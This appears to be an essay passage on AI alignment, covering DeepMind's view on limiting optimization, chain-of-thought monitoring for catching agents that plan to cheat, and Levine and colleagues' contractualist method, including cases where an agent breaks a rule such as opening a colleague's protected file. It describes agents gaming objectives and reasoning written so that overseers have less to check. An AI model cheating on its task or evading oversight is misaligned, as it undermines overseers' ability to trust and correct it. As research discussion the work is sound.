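Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* objects that limiting optimization in general reduces performance too much, but it accepts the intuition that finding a way to cheat takes more optimization than doing the task properly. It also acknowledges that hardly anyone has tested satisficers or quantilizers in the most advanced systems. It considers training an agent only on short-term results, with an overseer approving its plans, more promising. This method has prevented some multi-step cheating in experiments.

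The results on reasoning length partly support their objection. Fixed penalties reduced accuracy on hard problems, while penalties that adapted to the problem did not. The same document gives another reason to be cautious about penalizing written reasoning: a model that learns to write less gives overseers less to check. Overseers can catch an agent that plans to cheat by reading its chain of thought, and in one set of experiments this worked much better than watching its actions alone.

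An alternative is to spend little effort on routine decisions and more on important ones. Levine, Franklin and colleagues, in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose this for decisions that affect several people. Contractualism holds that the right choice is one that the people affected would agree to under fair conditions. Working out what they would agree to takes effort, so an AI system should choose among cheaper and more expensive methods. It might apply an existing rule, simulate a negotiation, or ask the people themselves. It picks the method m that maximises the expected value of

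Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δu_N − C(m)

where Δuᵢ is what person i gains from the resulting arrangement and C(m) is the cost of the method. Multiplying the gains favours arrangements that leave nobody out. Gains of 5 and 5 give 25, while gains of 10 and 1 give only 10, although their sum is larger.

Levine and colleagues tested the idea on four models with 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file belonging to a colleague who can't be reached. In half of the cases, keeping to the usual rule was right. In the other half, breaking it would benefit everyone affected. Models told to follow rules used few tokens but did badly on the second half. Models that simulated a negotiation were almost always right but used the most tokens. Models told to judge first how unusual the case was and how much was at stake, and then to choose a method, fell in between on both accuracy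 and token use.

The proposal answers DeepMind's objection, since it doesn't limit effort uniformly. It also includes the neighbour's interests in the objective, which a charge alone can't do. But it is still a cost-sensitive optimizer with the same exchange-rate problem. Measuring one person's gains in units a tenth as large makes the product ten times larger. This doesn't change which agreement is best, but it makes every expensive method seem ten times more worthwhile.

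The cost-sensitive optimizer was worrying in a hospital because its effort also rises with the stakes, so it would search hardest there for plans that exploit the proxy's errors. Levine and colleagues want the extra effort to go into working out what other people would accept, which is closer to checking a plan than to searching for a better one. A designer could separate the two by charging for each new plan but making certain checks mandatory. The painter would then test the paint even if its objective left out the neighbour, but someone would have to know beforehand that paint needs testing.

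Their method also relies on the agent's first impression of the stakes. If a case looks routine, the agent applies a rule and skips the thinking that might have shown the case was unusual. Levine and colleagues wrote the cases and decided the right answers themselves, so the models had a clear description of who would gain or lose. An agent at work would have to find this out and would be charged for the information.
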